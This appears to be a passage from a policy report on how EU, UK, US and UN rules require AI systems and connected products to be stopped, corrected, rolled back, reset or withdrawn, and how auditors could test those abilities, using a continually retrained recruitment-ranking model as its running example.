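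Under the Act, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The retailer is both for the ranking model.

| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including Article 93 | August 2, 2026 |
| Articles 14, 15 and 20, for listed uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
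| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Article 43, which covers assessing systems before they enter service, formally applies already but will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU postponed those rules because technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

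A high-risk system that enters service before its compliance date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether nightly training counts as such a change. If the retailer only feeds new decisions into the same training procedure, the design arguably stays the same, and the model could remain exempt indefinitely even though its behaviour changes every day.

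### Stopping, correcting and withdrawing a system

Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Both duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Reversing an output changes a single decision. If a recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, the model that rejected her does not change.

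An auditor can test the stop by having staff use it on an unannounced day and measuring the time until no application gets a new ranking. The auditor should also check that a person picks up the applications in progress at that moment, since the stop is safe only if someone does.

Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if the provider has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. The Act defines a recall as taking a system out of service, disabling it or getting it back from the organisations that use it. A withdrawal only stops further supply, so customers who already have the system keep it.

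A rollback can serve as the correction if the earlier version complied. If the ranking model began to mark down applicants over fifty on night 140, returning to the night-139 version would fix this. But if the model had done so since launch, every saved version would have the same fault, and the retailer would have to retrain the model or switch it off.

When a national authority finds a breach, Article 79 lets it set a deadline of at most 15 working days (about three weeks). The retailer restored its support assistant in under four hours, and rebuilding it without the contractor's examples would take a little over 13 days. The retailer could therefore restore or rebuild a ranking model of similar size before the deadline. Rebuilding every version that used one customer's data would take about 29 days, so the retailer would have to disable the model in the meantime.

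Article 26 requires deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

A hasty rollback can destroy evidence. After a serious incident, such as a death, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later findings about the cause. A rollback is a corrective action rather than an investigation, so this requirement probably doesn't cover it. But if a retailer overwrote the night-200 version, the authorities could no longer examine it. The retailer can avoid this by notifying them before the switch and keeping the faulty version in read-only storage.

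### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the Act comes closest to requiring backups. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore choose another method and keep no earlier version. None of the Act's articles on oversight, robustness, corrective action, conformity assessment or enforcement requires rollback as such.

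Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the ranking model starts to place graduates of one university slightly too high. Recruiters interview more of them, those interviews become training data, and the preference grows. Restoring an old version would remove the preference from the weights but not from the stored decisions, so further training could bring it back.

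To show that it controls this loop, the retailer could have recruiters judge a random 5% of applications without seeing the ranking. If the recruiters choose the university's graduates less often in this group than in the rest, the ranking is influencing its own training data. The retailer also needs to record which version ranked each applicant, so that it can retrain without the decisions that a faulty version influenced.

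Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a system that has already passed one is substantially modified. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count.

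Rolling back to an earlier version is also a change, so the retailer should include it in that description, along with the tests an old version has to pass and the people who may order the rollback. The description should also list mixed versions, because if staff combined the night-139 weights with a current filter in an emergency and nobody had foreseen this, the result might count as a substantial modification. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how this rule works in practice.

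The Act's record-keeping rules require the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system enters service, including how the version relates to previous ones, and automatic logs for at least six months, subject to other laws. Neither duty covers the model's weights, so these rules do not require the provider to keep old models. On night 200, the retailer could have deleted every old version of the weights, along with the logs from about the first 17 nights, and still had complete documentation.

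### What inspectors may see

For recruitment and most other listed uses, only the provider assesses the system. Other systems go to a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess products. A notified body can demand further tests or run its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and it has exhausted all other reasonable means.

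National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. An inspector can learn more from these materials about how a provider built its system than about whether the provider can restore an old version. For example, an inspector could read every document about night 139 without learning that the files no longer load.

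The July 2026 amendments gave wider powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. With some exceptions, it now supervises systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model underneath, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Osborne Clarke shows that the AI Office can:

- order a company to give it access to a system and explain it
- order the company to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance
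- inspect the company remotely or on site, and appoint independent auditors
- impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The retention power is probably the closest the Act comes to making a company keep old versions, if "data" includes model weights. A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. For example, the company could promise to keep thirty nightly versions and restore any of them within four hours. The AI Office could then use surprise drills to check that the company can roll back, even though the Act doesn't require it to have that ability.

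### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Some models serve many purposes and become part of other companies' products, like the language model underneath the retailer's assistant. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer of such a model to comply with its duties, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask the developer to take measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm at EU level.

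Rolling back to an earlier model could be one such measure, but Article 93 doesn't mention it. A developer could also comply by switching the model off. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 under a US order shows that a developer can do this even when a model has no previous version.

A withdrawal can also affect companies down the supply chain, as when a supplier retires a base model. If the Commission had the retailer's base model withdrawn, the retailer might lose the right or the ability to use any of its saved versions, since they are all built on that model. Its recovery plan should therefore include at least one version built on a different base model, or a way to serve customers without the assistant.

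### Resetting a product to its original state

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is more explicit about resets. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, and its main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. According to the copy of Annex I at cyberresilienceact.eu, products must have secure default settings, "including the possibility to reset the product to its original state". This requirement applies where a risk assessment shows it is relevant, and a manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

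Suppose the retailer sells a smart speaker that learns its owner's habits. A reset that restored all the original factory software could bring back old security holes, and the same annex requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates. A sensible design would erase the settings and everything the speaker had learned, but keep the security fixes or reinstall them immediately.

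If the manufacturer's servers also store what the speaker has learned, the reset arguably has to cover that data too, because the Act treats remote processing that a product depends on as part of the product.

An auditor can test this without the manufacturer's help, which is rare:

1. Buy two speakers and leave one in its box.
2. Use the other for a month and teach it some unusual preferences.
3. Reset it, then set up both speakers with new accounts.
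4. Ask both the same questions many times and compare the answers with an equality test.
5. Sign in to the old account and look for the preferences there.

If the speakers had the same software, different answers would show that something had survived the reset. Matching answers wouldn't prove that nothing had survived, because the test could have missed it.

Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. The system must still have a stop button and comply with the rule on feedback loops, even if it has a good reset.

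### Vehicles whose update fails

Cars are largely outside the AI Act's high-risk rules because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle laws. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers their software updates. According to the software company itemis, it has been mandatory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

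When an update fails, the regulation accepts either restoring the previous version or putting the vehicle into a safe state. Summaries of the regulation differ on this point. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, and the certification company UL both describe restoration as a requirement, whereas itemis writes that the vehicle must reach a safe state. An unofficial copy of the regulation on Glama defines a safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk, so a parked car that will not start might qualify.

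Restoration under this rule is also narrower than a rollback because it covers only updates that fail to install. Tesla's version 10.3 installed and then caused some cars to brake for no reason. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, but a manufacturer in a country that does could pass every test of failed updates and still be unable to undo an update like version 10.3.

Manufacturers must also identify their software versions. UL explains that each regulated function gets an identification number, or RXSWIN. For steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, the number is RX79 followed by the manufacturer's code for the version. If a car restores its old steering software, the old number should reappear. But the manufacturer assigns the number, so it is weaker evidence than a hash that an inspector calculates from the installed files. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* lists a document on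 interpreting a later set of amendments on these numbers, so manufacturers should not rely on the 2021 text alone.

Approval authorities check compliance before a vehicle type goes on sale. In the UK, that authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency, whose *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard. An inspector can test restoration directly by interrupting an update at several points and checking which software the car runs afterward. According to Zastrow, an update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, so the inspector should also try starting one with a weak battery.

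### Changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. The FDA's non-binding guidance for AI devices recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

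The guidance resembles Article 43(4), and it allows for a rollback. Suppose hospitals use software that detects tumours in scans and gets a new model every three months. The manufacturer's plan could require every hospital to return to the previous version within a day if the new model misses more than 5% of confirmed tumours. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer has to follow it, even though the guidance is voluntary.

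An auditor would want to see a rollback drill at a hospital, because an old model may not accept images from a new scanner. Rolling back doesn't correct reports that doctors have already received, so the plan should specify who will review the scans again.

### Voluntary guidance on recovery and deactivation

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closer to addressing rollback than the AI Act does. Under the code, operators should be able to restore a "known good state" as part of their disaster planning. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which builds on the UK code, includes the same expectation. Both are voluntary, but a customer can make either binding by writing it into a contract.

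"State" is a useful word because it can include prompts, filters and memory as well as weights. But the operator has to decide which state was good. A version that passes its tests, like the retailer's from night 157, may already contain the cause of the fault. An auditor should ask how the operator determined when the fault began, as well as whether the chosen version runs.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. Superseding a system could mean replacing it with an earlier version, but an organisation that can only switch a system off also follows the recommendation. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*,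 Saparning (2026) criticises the framework for not setting thresholds or settling whether a system may be used.

### Whether audit laws reach rollback

US states have begun to legislate on AI audits, including through Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. Whether an auditor can test a rollback under such a law depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety plan would consider rollback only if the plan promises it. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, but a rule about who may work as an auditor doesn't by itself add a rollback test.

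To make a surprise drill possible, a law or contract would have to let the auditor choose which version to restore and on what day, set a deadline for restoring it, and give the auditor enough access to check the result. Without these terms, a written procedure might satisfy the auditor.

### Permission that an authority can revoke

Saparning proposes a stronger system, in which every high-risk deployment would need a digital certificate that an authority could later suspend or revoke. It would work as follows:

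1. The operator collects evidence, such as test reports, security findings and monitoring plans, and hashes all of it.
2. An assessor gives the deployment scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability.
3. If every score reaches its threshold, the authority signs a certificate that contains a hash of the audit file, the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date.
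4. Regulators, insurers and customers can check at any time whether the certificate is still valid.
5. The authority revokes or suspends it after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the law.

Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be above a minimum, so taken literally, a deployment could fail because its risk is too low. The scales for risk and for effects on third parties presumably have to be reversed. The control score covers shutdown and human override but doesn't explicitly include restoring an earlier version.

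To allow a rollback, the authority would have to keep an older version authorised when it revoked the current one. Suppose each of the retailer's versions had its own certificate. The night-139 certificate would still be valid on night 200 if certificates lasted 90 days, but if they lasted only 30, it would have expired on night 169. The retailer would then need permission to return to the older version during an emergency.

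The AI Act already has a limited form of this. A notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate of a system that no longer complies, but a provider that assesses its own recruitment model has no such certificate. An EU database will also show whether certain high-risk systems are in service, no longer in service or recalled. Its entries cover systems rather than nightly versions, so the retailer's customers couldn't use it to find out that the version from night 200 was forbidden and the one from night 139 was allowed.

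One objection to revocable certificates is the amount of work they require. If assessing a version took one working day, a model with a new version every night would need more than one and a half full-time assessors. An authority could reduce the work by approving a range of changes in advance, but the certificate would then be weaker evidence about any particular version.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The evidence might include successful attacks on the model, which would help criminals if it leaked. Publishing only the hash of the audit file reveals nothing useful, but somebody at the authority still has to read the file. Bluemke and colleagues warn that an overseer with full access could misuse that access, and the same risk applies here. The AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Deleting the evidence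 early would help keep it secret, but it could leave a later investigator without the evidence behind a certificate.

Revocation also makes the authority's signing key a target, because an attacker who stole it could disable a hospital's working system or authorise a dangerous one. Requiring several people to sign, with keys stored offline, would reduce this risk but slow an urgent revocation. Designers must also decide what happens when a system can't reach the revocation list. If it stops, a network failure could shut down every certified system, but if it continues, an operator could keep a revoked version running by blocking the connection. A reasonable compromise would be to let the system keep running for a short grace period, such as an hour for a customer-support assistant and longer for a hospital system with no good substitute.

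### Matching the evidence to the rules

| Rule | What must be possible | Who checks | Evidence that would show it | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Halt the system in a safe state and override its output | The provider or a notified body, then national authorities or the AI Office | A timed, unannounced stop | Whether any earlier version can run |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Withstand faults and limit feedback loops; backups are optional | The same | Version identifiers on outputs, sealed training records and decisions made without the model | Whether every biased example is out of the training data |
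| AI Act, Articles 20 and 79 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | National authorities or the AI Office | Tests for the fault, plus an equality test or attestation if the correction is a rollback | Whether copies of the faulty version survive |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Make planned changes without a new assessment | The provider or a notified body | Hashes and drill results for each planned combination of parts | How an unplanned combination would behave |
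| AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office | Failed requests from outside accounts, and confirmation from every reseller | Who still has downloaded weights |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Reset a product to its original state | The manufacturer or an assessment body, then national authorities | Comparison of a used and reset product with a new one | Whether traces remain that the questions didn't reveal |
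| UN Regulation 156 | Restore the previous version or reach a safe state after a failed update | Vehicle approval authorities | Interrupted updates, and hashes of the software afterward | Recovery from a faulty update that installs correctly |
| FDA guidance on change plans (not binding; an authorised plan is) | Make the changes described in the plan | The FDA | A drill at a hospital, if the plan includes rollback | Whether doctors have corrected earlier reports |
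| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Restore a known good state | The operator, or a customer's auditor | A surprise drill, and records that date the fault | Whether the restored state has an undiscovered fault |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | The organisation itself | A timed shutdown, with named people responsible | Whether the organisation can restore an earlier version |
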